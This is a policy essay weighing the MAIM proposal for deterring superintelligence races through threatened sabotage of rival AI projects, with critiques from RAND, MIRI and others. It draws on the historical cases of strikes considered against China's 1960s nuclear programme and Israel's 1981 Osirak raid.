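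The weight is also likely to rise as a breakthrough approaches, because a government that fears subjugation cares less about its own losses and more about what its rival keeps. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) warns that fear of "trampling", in which a state with dominant AI threatens another country's survival, may tempt adversaries into preventive conflict. If the weight reached 1.2 on both sides, even equally matched rivals would each gain 18 points from wrecking each other's AI. They could gain the same 18 points without an attack by agreeing to close 90 percent of both sectors.

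In nuclear deterrence, the hostage is also separate from the threat. A city held hostage gives its government a reason not to launch missiles, but destroying the city does not stop the missiles. A data centre on the verge of a dangerous breakthrough is both the hostage and the threat. An attacker that destroys it loses some leverage over the owner but also removes the threat, at least for a time.

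### Does MAIM cause the danger or inherit it?

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) warned in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary on the proposal, that it could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Neither side would know when its rival's project had become critically dangerous. Each would watch the other with near paranoia, and one might eventually misread what it saw.

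Hendrycks and Khoja accept most of this description, including that poor intelligence and sudden advances could well lead to early or mistaken attacks. But they deny that MAIM is to blame, because a race to superintelligence would create the same fears under any policy. They regard escalation as unavoidable if states are rational and do nothing to cooperate. In their view, MAIM's agreed escalation ladder, talks about what each side will not tolerate, and inspections should make attacks less likely than in an unregulated race.

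This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the danger would go away if governments ignored MAIM. It is a weaker defence of leaving sites exposed, since governments could hold the same talks and allow the same inspections while protecting them. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that an opaque and heavily hardened race would bring panic. Panic seems most likely while states are still hardening their sites. The commenter who defended MAIM suggests that a state could threaten to attack a large underground data centre before its owner finished it. A world of hardened sites might therefore be calmer than one of exposed sites but dangerous to reach, because a rival would know that its chance to strike was running out.

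The RAND commentary also called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja say this confuses self-defence with aggression. In their view, the state that seeks total dominance is the coercive one, and a rival that sabotages it is trying to keep a balance of power. They suggest that a bid for dominance through superintelligence could itself count as an act of war. Wildeford and Delaney observe that nearly everyone now treats training an AI as normal and bombing a data centre as outrageous. Hendrycks and Khoja expect that to change as officials grasp the stakes, and note that mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear balance in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked, would have sounded absurd in 1930. They may be right about where opinion will end up, but if only one country has changed its mind by the time it strikes, the victim will see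 what the attacker considers self-defence as an unprovoked attack on a private company.

### A deterrent without a second strike

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made MAD work. A nuclear attack crosses an obvious line, and the victim can see it coming and knows who launched it. The victim's weapons are very likely to survive the attack and get through the attacker's defenses. Governments rarely lose control of a nuclear weapon, and everyone understands the situation. Wildeford and Delaney conclude that AI lacks the obvious line, visibility, attribution and shared understanding, and they are unsure about the other three.

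In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (2026), Mazarr made the more basic objection that MAIM "inverts the true logic of Cold War MAD." Peace held because both superpowers kept a secure second strike, so neither could strike first without facing retaliation. Under MAIM, states enforce the rules by striking first.

Hendrycks and Khoja had already answered the general comparison between MAIM and MAD. They say MAD relies on retaliation, while MAIM relies on what they call preemption, like American action against Iran's nuclear programme. In their account of MAIM, a state disrupts a dangerous project when it sees the danger, without waiting to be attacked, so it does not matter whether anyone can retaliate. Identifying the attacker also matters little, because a developer that expects sabotage has a reason to hold back whoever the saboteur is. They add that MAD has lasted even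 though the world never fully met its assumptions.

*Superintelligence Strategy* is right that sabotage can discourage a project without any second strike. But the second strike kept the nuclear balance stable, because a government that feared an attack could wait, knowing it could still retaliate afterwards. MAIM needs another source of stability. By the paper's own account, an exposed site is hardly a hostage for its owner's good conduct towards other countries, since the owner could lose it without having attacked anyone. The site is safe only as long as rivals do not believe that the work inside has become too dangerous.

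Mazarr also doubts that there will be a single decisive moment to strike. He expects superintelligence to come in many small steps, earlier in some fields than in others, and reports that Chinese experts do not currently see a moment of decisive defeat approaching. He prefers pledges not to attack, combined with resilience. Hendrycks and Khoja think an intelligence recursion could make progress much more abrupt. States have little need for MAIM if Mazarr is right about the pace, and they may not have time to use it carefully if progress is very abrupt. MAIM fits best between these two cases, when a dash to superintelligence takes many months and a rival can track it.

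### Red lines and time

MIRI's essay lists seven conditions for deterrence, based partly on Mazarr's work. They include the requirements described earlier, that the deterring state can monitor its red lines, has announced them, and has the means and will to enforce them. The rival must also be unable to do the forbidden thing without crossing a red line, the threatened harm must outweigh what the rival hopes to gain, and the rival must care about such harms and gains at all.

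MIRI sees the red line as the biggest problem. Hendrycks has suggested drawing it at thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. MIRI objects that this is about as late as a state could possibly react, and that a developer can approach it gradually by automating a little more research each month. An earlier line has problems too, because a model that programs better will usually be better at AI research as well. Developers can also improve a model considerably after its training run ends, and even they often cannot predict what it will be able to do.

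Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections, a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, not the days or weeks that worry Abecassis. If it were faster, inspections could support an earlier line with more room for error. They also deny that deterrence needs exact lines. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, though nobody has tested how destructive it would have to be. Similarly, courts enforce laws that depend on the word "reasonable". Hendrycks and Khoja agree that a threshold as vague as "AGI" would not work, but they think governments could begin with a fairly loose one and make it more exact through talks. If talks failed, the rival would learn from an early, limited attack that it had gone too far.

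Oscar Delaney's later review for IAPS gives a similar example: Russia does not know exactly what one of its aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, and this uncertainty still makes it more careful. Vague lines clearly can deter, but in these examples both sides can recognize the offence when it happens, because the power goes out or an aircraft enters foreign airspace. The automation of research, by contrast, happens gradually inside a company. Jason Ross Arnold's article *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that rivals will find it harder to follow each other's progress than MAIM assumes.

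A developer learns nothing about its rival's red lines if saboteurs make a failed training run look like an ordinary fault. An open attack does communicate those red lines, but by then the two governments are already some way up the escalation ladder. The ladder is also less useful to a government that thinks it has only a few weeks left, which may skip the lower steps because mild measures take time to work and might lead the other side to improve its defences.

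MIRI also considers the argument about inspections circular, because a state is supposed to obtain inspections by threatening sabotage but cannot tell when sabotage is justified until it has inspections. MIRI thinks a state might escape this by threatening things unrelated to dangerous AI, which would look much like blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja are more hopeful. They expect states to prefer mutual visibility and leverage to an all-out race that each treats as a national emergency, and they expect reluctant states to give way under pressure. They also argue that no wary state would accept a halt in development unless it could detect and stop cheating, so the ability to sabotage might have to come before any agreement.

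### What sabotage can achieve

Even a justified attack might achieve little. In its essay, MIRI expects sabotage to delay a project without stopping it, since saved copies of the model and much of the hardware would survive. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. A state that believes the winner will dominate the world may accept a delay. MIRI concludes that the threat would need to extend to targets outside AI. This would change it from deterrence by denial, which works by making the project fail, to deterrence by punishment, which works by making the project's owner suffer. MIRI considers punishment much more likely to escalate.

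Rehman and colleagues argue that a racing state might as well continue, because it loses its programme if it stops and loses the same thing if it continues and a rival sabotages it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to race. That state would have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research. It might choose safer methods if rivals tied their threats to the riskiest ones, such as a recursion. If it kept hardening its sites and refusing to negotiate while its rivals escalated, they would have good evidence of its intentions and could "justifiably consider sober next steps." Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that any state would in practice pursue dominance whatever the consequences if it expected this response.

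The "next steps" would presumably be larger attacks, so this reply seems to confirm MIRI's prediction that denial will turn into punishment. It also treats hardening as evidence of hostility. Sometimes it will be, but a state also has reason to harden its sites once a rival starts sabotaging them.

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that a state would dare to begin attacking a rival's AI sites. The United States declared in its 2018 nuclear posture review that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might choose to risk American dominance rather than nuclear war. Mazarr adds that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja note, however, that intelligence agencies and cyber commands already have the job of spying on a rival's technology and preparing to disrupt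 it. This makes the lower steps of the ladder believable, but it does less to support the upper ones, which political leaders would have to approve.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also argues that China or the United States would be unlikely to go to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless, and that many policymakers will probably dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But it suggests that a government might accept some risk of nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if it saw an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves. Doubts about a state's willingness to strike would therefore probably fade as a breakthrough approached, and a rival used to ignoring threats could be surprised by an attack.

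Delaney quantifies these doubts in his review for IAPS. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone built superintelligence. He gives a 60 percent chance that China, expecting this, would set American AI back by at least six months, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplied together, these estimates give MAIM about a 25 percent chance of working as predicted. They also imply about a 17 percent chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks and the United States does not back down. In some of those cases the United States might simply carry on under attack, but others would presumably lead to war.

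His three estimates are personal judgements, and he admits that they affect one another. For example, China is less likely to attack if it expects a violent reply. He also points out in his review that China's long-range missiles apparently cannot deliver a conventional strike that the United States would know to be non-nuclear. China might hold back for that reason. If it attacked anyway, the United States would have to judge whether the missiles carried nuclear warheads while they were still in the air.

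Milder options matter a great deal because without them a state could attack only with missiles. *Against Racing to AGI* warns that this would happen if AI projects could resist cyberattack and other sabotage. Even imperfect defences could have this effect if one worried state lacks the skill to get in, or can get in but cannot do enough damage. Large AI projects may be able to use their own AI systems to find and fix security flaws, so the milder options could disappear quickly. The paper describes a scenario in which a state fires missiles at a data centre because it wrongly thinks the most advanced training run is there, perhaps after the other side has started hiding its work.

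Delaney lists stopping short of the highest level of cybersecurity as an option for anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* raises the possibility of an international ban on putting data centres in bunkers or on submarines. It also asks whether repeated sabotage can work at all, since each side will use up its methods of attack while the other improves its defences. Deliberately weak cybersecurity is uncomfortable to recommend, because a government would be asking its companies to accept theft in order to make bombing less likely.

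### Protect, threaten, reassure

Mueller's chapter in the Perry World House collection considers how a state can avoid being attacked. He sorts the state's options into three groups, and exposure is a small part of one.

A state can protect its AI with active defences, concealment, stronger buildings and software, or spare capacity. Most of these measures work without anyone having to believe a promise or a threat. However, they have to be paid for in advance, and an attacker can target whatever remains unprotected. Mueller cautions in a footnote that denial still depends on attacks not being cheap. If they are, even a tiny chance of success gives a rival reason to try. For example, if delaying the leader's project is worth a billion dollars to the attacker, a cyberattack that costs a million is worth attempting at any chance of success above one in a thousand. The hardened site in the previous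 section's calculation was safe when an attack cost 25, but if the cost falls to 1, an attack is worthwhile once the rival's project has a one in ten chance of being decisive.

Protection works best when the attacker also fears retaliation, and Mueller's second option is to threaten it. Large armed forces and nuclear weapons may already do much to deter a large-scale attack on American or Chinese AI. Smaller attacks are harder to deter because a threat to respond massively to minor sabotage is hard to believe, and because the attacker may expect to stay hidden. An exact red line makes a threat more credible but also shows the opponent how far it can safely go. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends that the United States commit itself to specific responses, such as sanctions, if another state steals model weights or attacks AI infrastructure. Under this proposal, the United States would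 keep the detailed plan largely secret and publish a shorter, vaguer version. This policy would support the hostage reading because an attacker would face worse consequences for striking an exposed site, but it would also weaken the threat of sabotage on which MAIM depends.

The remaining option is to reassure the rival, so that not attacking looks better. Mueller gives the example of Japan in 1941, which entered a disastrous war because its leaders thought the alternative was worse. Reassurance could include joint AI development, more openness, or deliberately leaving American AI infrastructure open to preventive attack, for which he cites Hendrycks and colleagues. A country that others can punish is less frightening. But he thinks this works only if those others believe they could punish it severely enough to control its behaviour, and he doubts that the nuclear example carries over. A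 few warheads can do enormous damage, and the superpowers were vulnerable mainly because missile defence is so difficult, though neither wanted to be.

American AI is also large, has many duplicate parts and belongs mostly to private companies. Mueller says that making it vulnerable enough to reassure anyone would be hard physically and politically. Exposed sites can reassure a rival only while it can still strike them. If the AI gave its owner dominance, the owner could protect the sites or disarm the rival, and the reassurance would end when the rival most needed it. Delaney similarly argues that promises a state makes before it becomes dominant would be very difficult to enforce afterwards.

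Mueller thinks the best strategy will combine all three approaches, but he warns that a state cannot maximize both protection and vulnerability. His recommendations lean towards protection. He favours reducing the weaknesses that might invite an attack and not exaggerating what AGI will do for whoever gets it. He also favours dialogue with China. His later paper with Frelinger, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), goes further and makes resilience the centre of the strategy.

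### Fewer people in the way

The proposal to build data centres in remote places looks like the least controversial part of MAIM. Delaney includes remote siting among the measures for people who favour MAIM, because it should reduce the loss of life and the risk of escalation after an attack.

But remote siting could also make an attack more likely. Mueller observes that a state can make its threats more credible by placing assets near civilians, because an attack there seems more likely to lead to escalation. Moving the assets to a desert has the opposite effect. The attacker expects less outrage, and the owner may find it hard to justify killing people in return for ruined machines. In the previous section's example, if remote siting cut the expected loss from retaliation from 20 to 10, an attack would become worthwhile once the chance that the project was decisive reached 24 percent, rather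 than 47 percent.

Whether putting AI sites in remote areas lowers the risk of a major war depends on how much more often states would attack them there. Suppose a strike near a city has a 20 percent chance of starting a major war and a strike in a remote area has a 10 percent chance. Remote siting then lowers the risk only if it less than doubles the chance of a strike. It would still spare the people who would otherwise have lived near the target, which is a strong reason to do it anyway. The case would be stronger if the owner also made clear that it would treat an attack on a remote site as seriously as one near a city, though its rival might not believe it.

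City avoidance also fits awkwardly with the rest of the proposal. Hendrycks and colleagues treat data centres like cities when they compare their plan with the ABM Treaty, but like missile silos when they decide where to build the centres. The superpowers put silos in sparsely populated areas because they expected the enemy to target them.

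## China's nuclear programme in the 1960s: strikes considered and not made

In the early 1960s China was building its first nuclear weapons at a few large sites that the United States could have bombed. American officials studied the idea from early 1963 until a month before China's first test, on 16 October 1964. In 1969 Soviet officials asked other governments how they would react if the Soviet Union attacked the programme. Neither country attacked. China had never agreed to leave its sites open to attack and hid them as well as it could, but they were still within reach of stronger rivals that feared a nuclear-armed China.

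### Kennedy's anonymous airplane

Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, reconstructed the American debate from declassified papers. They found contingency plans and secret approaches to other governments, although McGeorge Bundy, President Kennedy's national security adviser, later called the debate mere talk. In January 1963 Bundy told the director of the CIA that Kennedy thought a nuclear China would be "intolerable" and that the United States should be ready to act if China would not stop. William Foster, who ran the government's arms control agency, remembered Kennedy wondering aloud about "an anonymous airplane" that could take out the Chinese facilities, since "they've only got a couple". Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, mentioned an "accidental drop" on the sites in his diary entry for 21 June 1963 about a White House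 meeting. The State Department's published record omits that passage, according to the National Security Archive's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014).

The US military was less keen on using force. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff listed ways to force China into a nuclear test ban, from propaganda to the use of a tactical nuclear weapon, but General Curtis LeMay, their acting chairman, called overt force "unrealistic". He warned that China might break any promise it made under pressure, and that the United States had to expect retaliation and escalation if it attacked alone. The Chiefs thought China might give in quickly if the Soviet Union helped the United States.

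Kennedy therefore sought Soviet cooperation. Bundy raised the subject with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, in May 1963, without success. In July, Averell Harriman went to Moscow to negotiate the test ban, with instructions to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would take action against China's programme or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest. He said that nuclear weapons would make China "more restrained", because those who lacked them shouted the loudest. Burr and Richelson suspect that he also feared a scandal among communist parties if word of such talks leaked.

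Taiwan was more willing. Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of its leader, came to Washington in September 1963 and proposed sending commandos. Kennedy asked whether China would shoot down the planes carrying 300 to 500 men to a site as distant as Baotou. He did not want another Bay of Pigs, the failed landing in Cuba two years earlier. By December the Joint Chiefs had a plan for a conventional air attack, but it needed a great many flights. Burr and Richelson think the number of flights probably explains why the Chiefs also suggested studying a nuclear attack on the same targets.

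### What the photographs missed

American analysts relied mainly on satellites and on U-2 spy planes that Taiwanese pilots flew over the mainland. By mid-1963 these had photographed the plants at Baotou and Lanzhou, but the analysts misunderstood both. They assumed that China's first bomb would use plutonium, as other countries' had, and wrongly believed they had found a plutonium reactor at Baotou. At Lanzhou they saw a plant for enriching uranium, the other route to a bomb, but judged that it had room for only about 1,800 of the 4,000 stages it would need. The plant produced its first satisfactory bomb-grade uranium in January 1964.

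The forecasts were less accurate as a result. In July 1963 the analysts thought China might test a bomb as early as the start of 1964, but more probably in late 1964 or 1965. In August 1964 satellite photographs showed a tower at Lop Nur, in the western desert, and the analysts concluded that the test site could be ready within two months. They still expected no test before the end of the year, because they thought Baotou could not have made enough plutonium. Allen Whiting, a China specialist at the State Department, doubted that anyone would put up the tower without planning to use it soon. On 15 October, the day before China tested its bomb, CIA scientists conceded that a test could come at any time and predicted one within six to eight months.

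An attack based on this picture could easily have failed. Planners thought a sabotage team might destroy Baotou, but a raid there would have left Lanzhou running. Bombing both might have come too late. Workers at a third complex, Jiuquan, made the first bomb components in April 1964 and assembled a complete device in August, so by September losing the uranium plant would not have prevented the first test. A government trying to stop an AI training run could likewise hit the wrong site or strike too late.

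### Robert Johnson's two studies

Robert Johnson, an East Asia specialist on the State Department's planning staff, did the most thorough work on the problem. In his first study, finished in 1963, he concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the military balance in Asia, because American forces could strike China, China could not strike the United States, and China's leaders wanted the bomb chiefly to deter an attack. He did expect political trouble, because frightened neighbours might move closer to Beijing. Robert Komer, on the White House staff, told Bundy that if Johnson was right, there was less reason to attack.

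In the second study, the State Department's *An Exploration of the Possible Bases for Action Against the Chinese Communist Nuclear Facilities* (1964), Johnson examined four forms of attack: an American air raid, a Taiwanese air raid, sabotage by agents already in China, and a parachute drop of Taiwanese saboteurs. Taiwan lacked the aircraft for an air raid, and nobody had suitable agents in China. A hundred parachutists could badly damage a plant but not destroy it completely. American bombers could destroy one, but only in a "relatively heavy" attack, as George Rathjens of the arms control agency put it in his summary, *Destruction of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*.

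Even a successful raid would delay China's programme by perhaps four or five years. Johnson expected China to start again, probably underground and with stronger air defences. China might also retaliate against Taiwan or American bases in East Asia, and much of the world would see the raid as an unprovoked attack by a country unwilling to accept China as a major power. A raid would give India and Japan less reason to build their own bombs. Johnson considered this a real benefit, but he thought the Chinese threat did not justify "great political costs or high military risks".

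Johnson also looked for a way to make an attack legitimate. Other governments might accept one if China openly broke a worldwide arms agreement, but China would probably have the bomb before such an agreement could be negotiated. The red lines that MAIM needs could also come too late if talks move more slowly than the AI projects they are meant to restrain. In September 1964, a senior colleague suggested that the secretary of state hint at preventive action in a speech. Johnson objected that a warning would help China foil the attack and give it a justification for its programme. MAIM's supporters want governments to announce their threats, so they would have to accept both drawbacks.

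Some officials thought Robert Johnson had understated the danger. Bundy complained that a paper summarizing the first study "defused the issue too much". The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Considered ’64 Bombing to Keep China Nuclear-Free* reports that he had earlier written "I'm for this" on a memo about a possible strike, though Burr and Richelson find it unclear whether he meant an attack or more analysis. After China's test, Rathjens argued that losing its two or three largest cities would devastate the United States far more than a similar loss would devastate China, and that Johnson had undervalued the effect that striking China would have on other would-be nuclear powers.

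### The decision of September 1964

On 15 September 1964 Bundy met the secretaries of state and defense and the director of the CIA. They preferred letting China test its bomb to taking "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action", and President Johnson agreed the same day. They would reconsider if war broke out with China, and were still willing to discuss joint action with the Soviet Union. Ten days later Bundy raised the idea again with Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, who took a Chinese bomb for granted and said it had no importance against either superpower.

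The papers show what these men decided and which arguments their staffs had given them, but not which argument persuaded the president. He may never have seen Robert Johnson's full study of an attack, although the secretary of state had sent him a short summary with its main conclusion. Burr and Richelson infer that he considered a nuclear China tolerable and wanted above all to avoid a war with it, as he did later when he escalated in Vietnam. He was also seven weeks from an election, campaigning for peace against the hawkish Barry Goldwater. Burr and Richelson think the election made inaction more attractive but decline to say how much it mattered, because he had approved the approach to Moscow despite it.

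The United States probably decided against a strike because of what it expected to follow. A large raid deep inside China was difficult and expensive, but the Joint Chiefs had planned one, and most of the objections concerned its aftermath. The raid's size added to these concerns. Robert Johnson warned that even during a limited war, Beijing or Moscow could mistake so many bombers for the start of a general attack on China.

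Yet officials thought the aftermath of a strike was not worth risking only because they had come to expect so little harm from the bomb. In the earlier strike calculation, V had fallen while C remained high. Kennedy had known that an attack was dangerous and had kept looking for a way to make one. Nobody can say what he would have done had he lived to read the second study. American leaders let the deadline pass knowing that China, as a State Department spokesman told reporters, was a "long way" from being able to deliver a bomb. A government that expected a rival's AI to be decisive as soon as it was completed would have no such interval, so the restraint of 1964 is limited evidence that exposed AI sites would be safe.

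### Moscow asks the question

On 2 March 1969 Chinese troops ambushed a Soviet patrol on Zhenbao, a small disputed river island on the Sino-Soviet border. Gerson (2010), in *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict*, argues that Mao Zedong meant the ambush to deter Soviet aggression, but that Soviet leaders saw it as Chinese aggression. The Soviets appear to have struck back on 15 March. Over the following months they offered negotiations while making nuclear threats in newspapers and radio broadcasts, and in June their bombers practised attacks on Chinese nuclear facilities.

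On 18 August Boris Davydov, a Soviet diplomat in Washington, asked William Stearman of the State Department over lunch what the United States would do if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear installations. Stearman replied that the United States would be concerned and would want to keep out. The Soviets had put similar questions to communist parties in Australia, Finland and Italy.

Soviet leaders knew that China already had the bomb. The CIA credited it with fewer than ten medium-range missiles and a handful of bombers, all of which a capable enemy might destroy on the ground. Most Soviet military specialists did not expect this force to survive and retaliate. They were much more afraid of China's army, which could threaten Vladivostok, Khabarovsk and the Trans-Siberian Railway. Premier Zhou Enlai encouraged this fear when he told his Soviet counterpart, Alexei Kosygin, at Beijing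 airport on 11 September that China would regard an attack on its nuclear bases as war and fight to the end. American analysts thought Moscow would also have to consider that China could rebuild what a strike destroyed.

The reasons for Soviet restraint are less certain than the reasons for American restraint. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet official who later defected, recalled that the defence minister wanted to remove the Chinese threat for good with huge nuclear weapons. Nikolai Ogarkov, a senior officer, answered that a few bombs would hardly annihilate a country of China's size and that China would fight on relentlessly. Gerson finds no available evidence that Moscow seriously considered a nuclear strike, though it may have given more thought to a conventional one. He believes the Soviets made their threats and soundings mainly to frighten China into negotiating. If he is right, China's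 army deserves less credit for deterring an attack, because Moscow did not intend to make one.

American officials disagreed about how likely a Soviet strike was. The State Department put the chance well below 50 percent. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, took the possibility more seriously, particularly after intelligence showed that the Soviet air force in the Far East had stood down, a common step before an attack. At an earlier meeting, recorded in a document at the National Security Archive, the American official John Holdridge had warned a Soviet diplomat that a full-scale war could spread to other parts of the world. A Chinese magazine claimed in 2010 that Nixon had threatened nuclear retaliation, but Gerson found nothing in the available archives to support this.

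### Three false alarms in Beijing

China had dismissed the Soviet threats in March. But on 27 August the director of the CIA told reporters about the soundings, and Beijing immediately ordered preparations for war. Two weeks later, the pressure led it to agree to the airport meeting.

Even after agreeing to talk, the Chinese leaders feared that Kosygin's plane would be full of commandos. They then noticed that he had never explicitly ruled out a nuclear strike, and expected one on 1 October, China's national day. When no strike came, they took the delay as further proof that an attack was coming and decided it would happen when the Soviet negotiators arrived around 20 October. Mao left Beijing. On 18 October the defence minister, Lin Biao, without first asking Mao, ordered the armed forces to prepare for a surprise attack and the nuclear missile units to prepare for launch. As of 2010, Gerson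 knew of no other occasion on which China had put its nuclear forces on full alert.

He points out that Moscow might have detected the alert, mistaken it for preparations to fire and struck first. What Schelling called the reciprocal fear of surprise attack could have started a nuclear war that neither government wanted, after a Soviet threat that was probably a bargaining move. States that threatened sabotage to obtain AI inspections, as "Superintelligence Strategy" suggests, would be taking a similar risk.

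### Before and after China had weapons

Overlooking a factory in 1964 would have meant a shorter delay to China's programme than the attacker hoped for, but by 1969 the attacker might have lost a city if it overlooked a missile. For example, if China had ten nuclear weapons and a Soviet strike had an independent 95 percent chance of destroying each one, there would still have been a 40 percent chance that at least one survived.

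China's missiles gave both sides a new reason to act quickly. Bombing the Lanzhou plant in 1964 would not have reduced China's ability to retaliate. By 1969 the Soviet Union could hope to destroy most of China's missiles before their crews fired them, so China had reason to ready them before an attack. China's nuclear programme had changed from a set of exposed factories into something closer to the exposed weapons that worried Wohlstetter.

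China's leaders had little confidence in their nuclear weapons. Mao told a visitor in November 1968 that China was "in a sense, still a non-nuclear power". Soviet leaders worried most about retaliation by China's army, which an attack on the nuclear sites would have left almost untouched. This supports the idea that a country can safely leave valuable sites exposed if it can retaliate from somewhere else. But China's army was a much greater danger to the neighbouring Soviet Union than to the United States, which had only allies and bases within the army's reach.

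## Osirak 1981 and al-Kibar 2007: strikes on exposed reactors

Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and Syria's al-Kibar reactor in 2007, before either had started operating. Iraq and Syria had each relied on that one reactor for most of their nuclear ambitions, it was within Israel's reach, and neither country had a military comparable to China's with which to respond. The raids destroyed both reactors and brought almost no retaliation. They are good evidence that an exposed site can invite attack, but much weaker evidence that such an attack achieves the attacker's goals.

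### The deadline at Osirak

In 1975 France agreed to sell Iraq a research reactor, which became known as Osirak and stood just outside Baghdad. Iraq had wanted a different type that could make enough plutonium for five to eight bombs a year, but France declined to supply it. Osirak's location was well known. Foreign engineers were building it, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visited it because Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). According to Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq* (2005), Saddam Hussein, then vice president, publicly called the purchase "the first actual step in the production of an Arab atomic weapon."

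Israel escalated in steps much like those that MAIM's supporters later described. It failed to persuade France not to sell Iraq the reactor. In April 1979 its agents blew up reactor parts awaiting shipment in France, and it may also have murdered several people working for the programme. In October 1980 the head of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, told Prime Minister Menachem Begin that sabotage and assassination could not stop the project and that only an air strike would. The milder measures caused short delays, and their failure became an argument for bombing.

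Mossad expected the reactor to be fuelled and running by June 1981, although French technicians later gave the date as the end of the year. Begin argued that bombing it after that could send lethal radiation as far as Baghdad. An analyst at the US Congressional Research Service thought this very unlikely, but the Israeli government believed that a strike would soon become unacceptable. The cabinet had approved the raid in October 1980, by ten votes to six.

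This deadline had little to do with when Iraq might have a bomb. Some estimates in 1981 put that five to ten years away and others only one or two, according to Jewish Virtual Library's *Israel's Wars & Operations*. The head of Israeli military intelligence accepted the longer estimate and wanted to keep looking for another solution, while Begin acted on the shorter one. Even on Begin's estimate, Israel attacked at least a year before Iraq could have had a weapon, because it was about to lose the chance to strike with limited consequences. The end of a training run could create the same kind of deadline, and a government might then attack a project it would otherwise have watched for another year.

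### What the raid cost Israel

On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli F-16s escorted by F-15s destroyed the Osirak reactor in less than two minutes. The strike killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer, but no Israelis.

Iraq made no military reply at the time. It had been at war with Iran since the previous September, and in April an Iranian raid on one of its airbases had hit bombers that it might have used against Israel. Libya wanted to attack Israel's reactor at Dimona in revenge, but Fuhrmann reports in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that neither Iraq nor the Soviet Union showed much interest in helping. Iraq fired missiles at Dimona ten years later, during the Gulf War, but they landed nowhere near it.

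The Israeli ministers who opposed the raid had mainly feared its diplomatic consequences, and these were mild too. The UN Security Council condemned Israel unanimously. The United States voted for the resolution and suspended a delivery of fighter aircraft, but lifted the suspension after two months. Within days of the raid, Secretary of State Alexander Haig proposed to condemn Israel harshly but "draw the line on punishment," according to American documents described in the Wilson Center's *The Israeli Raid Against the Iraqi Reactor*. When the IAEA's members rejected the Israeli delegation's credentials in 1982, the American delegation walked out, and the United States did not fully return to the agency until February 1983.

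Osirak therefore came close to the case in the earlier calculation where nobody retaliates and a 3 percent chance that the rival's project is decisive justifies a strike. With so little to lose from a strike, Begin did not need good intelligence to justify one. He told critics that the alternative was another Holocaust. His promise that "we shall not allow any enemy to develop weapons of mass destruction," quoted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why Israel’s security doctrine won’t help it achieve strategic stability* (2025), became known as the Begin doctrine.

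Inspections did little to protect the reactor because Israel did not trust them. After Iranian aircraft bombed Osirak in September 1980, Iraq kept IAEA inspectors out for a few months, saying the building was unsafe. Iran's attack thus made the inspections less convincing to Israel. This is a problem for MAIM, which relies on inspections to reassure the same governments that are threatening sabotage.

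### Could Osirak have made a bomb?

Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, said in 2002 that the raid had delayed Iraq by as much as 15 years. Dick Cheney, the American defense secretary during the Gulf War, thanked the Israeli pilots for making his job easier. Kenneth Pollack, a former White House official, argued more carefully that the raid delayed Iraq just long enough for the sanctions and inspections that followed the 1991 war to end its chances for good.

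Reiter, a political scientist, thinks there was little for the Osirak raid to delay. The most advanced type of plutonium bomb needs about 5 kilograms of plutonium, and Iraq may not have been able to build that type. He collected vastly different estimates of how much plutonium Osirak could have produced in a year, including one from Jeremy Tamsett, whom he considers the raid's best defender.

| Who made the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
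|---|---|---|
| CIA | 1 kg | 5 years |
| Iraqi officials | 2 kg | 2½ years |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Israel | 8 kg | 7½ months |
| Tamsett | 25 kg | 10 weeks |

All of these assume that nobody noticed. The Congressional Research Service thought that even without inspections, producing enough material for one bomb would most likely have taken 10 to 30 years.

Somebody probably would have noticed if Iraq had used Osirak to make plutonium for a weapon. Iraq would have had to move highly radioactive rods in and out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times to make enough for one weapon. It would also have used far more French-supplied fuel than research required. Roger Richter, a former IAEA official, objected that Iraq could keep inspectors out on some pretext or do the work between their visits. Reiter answers that French technicians were always at the site and filed daily reports, and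 that France could have stopped the fuel deliveries. In the late 1970s France had also tried to switch Iraq to a less enriched fuel that was of little use for weapons. American documents released in 2021 strongly suggest that the European suppliers had already contained Iraq's ambitions, according to The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor* (2021).

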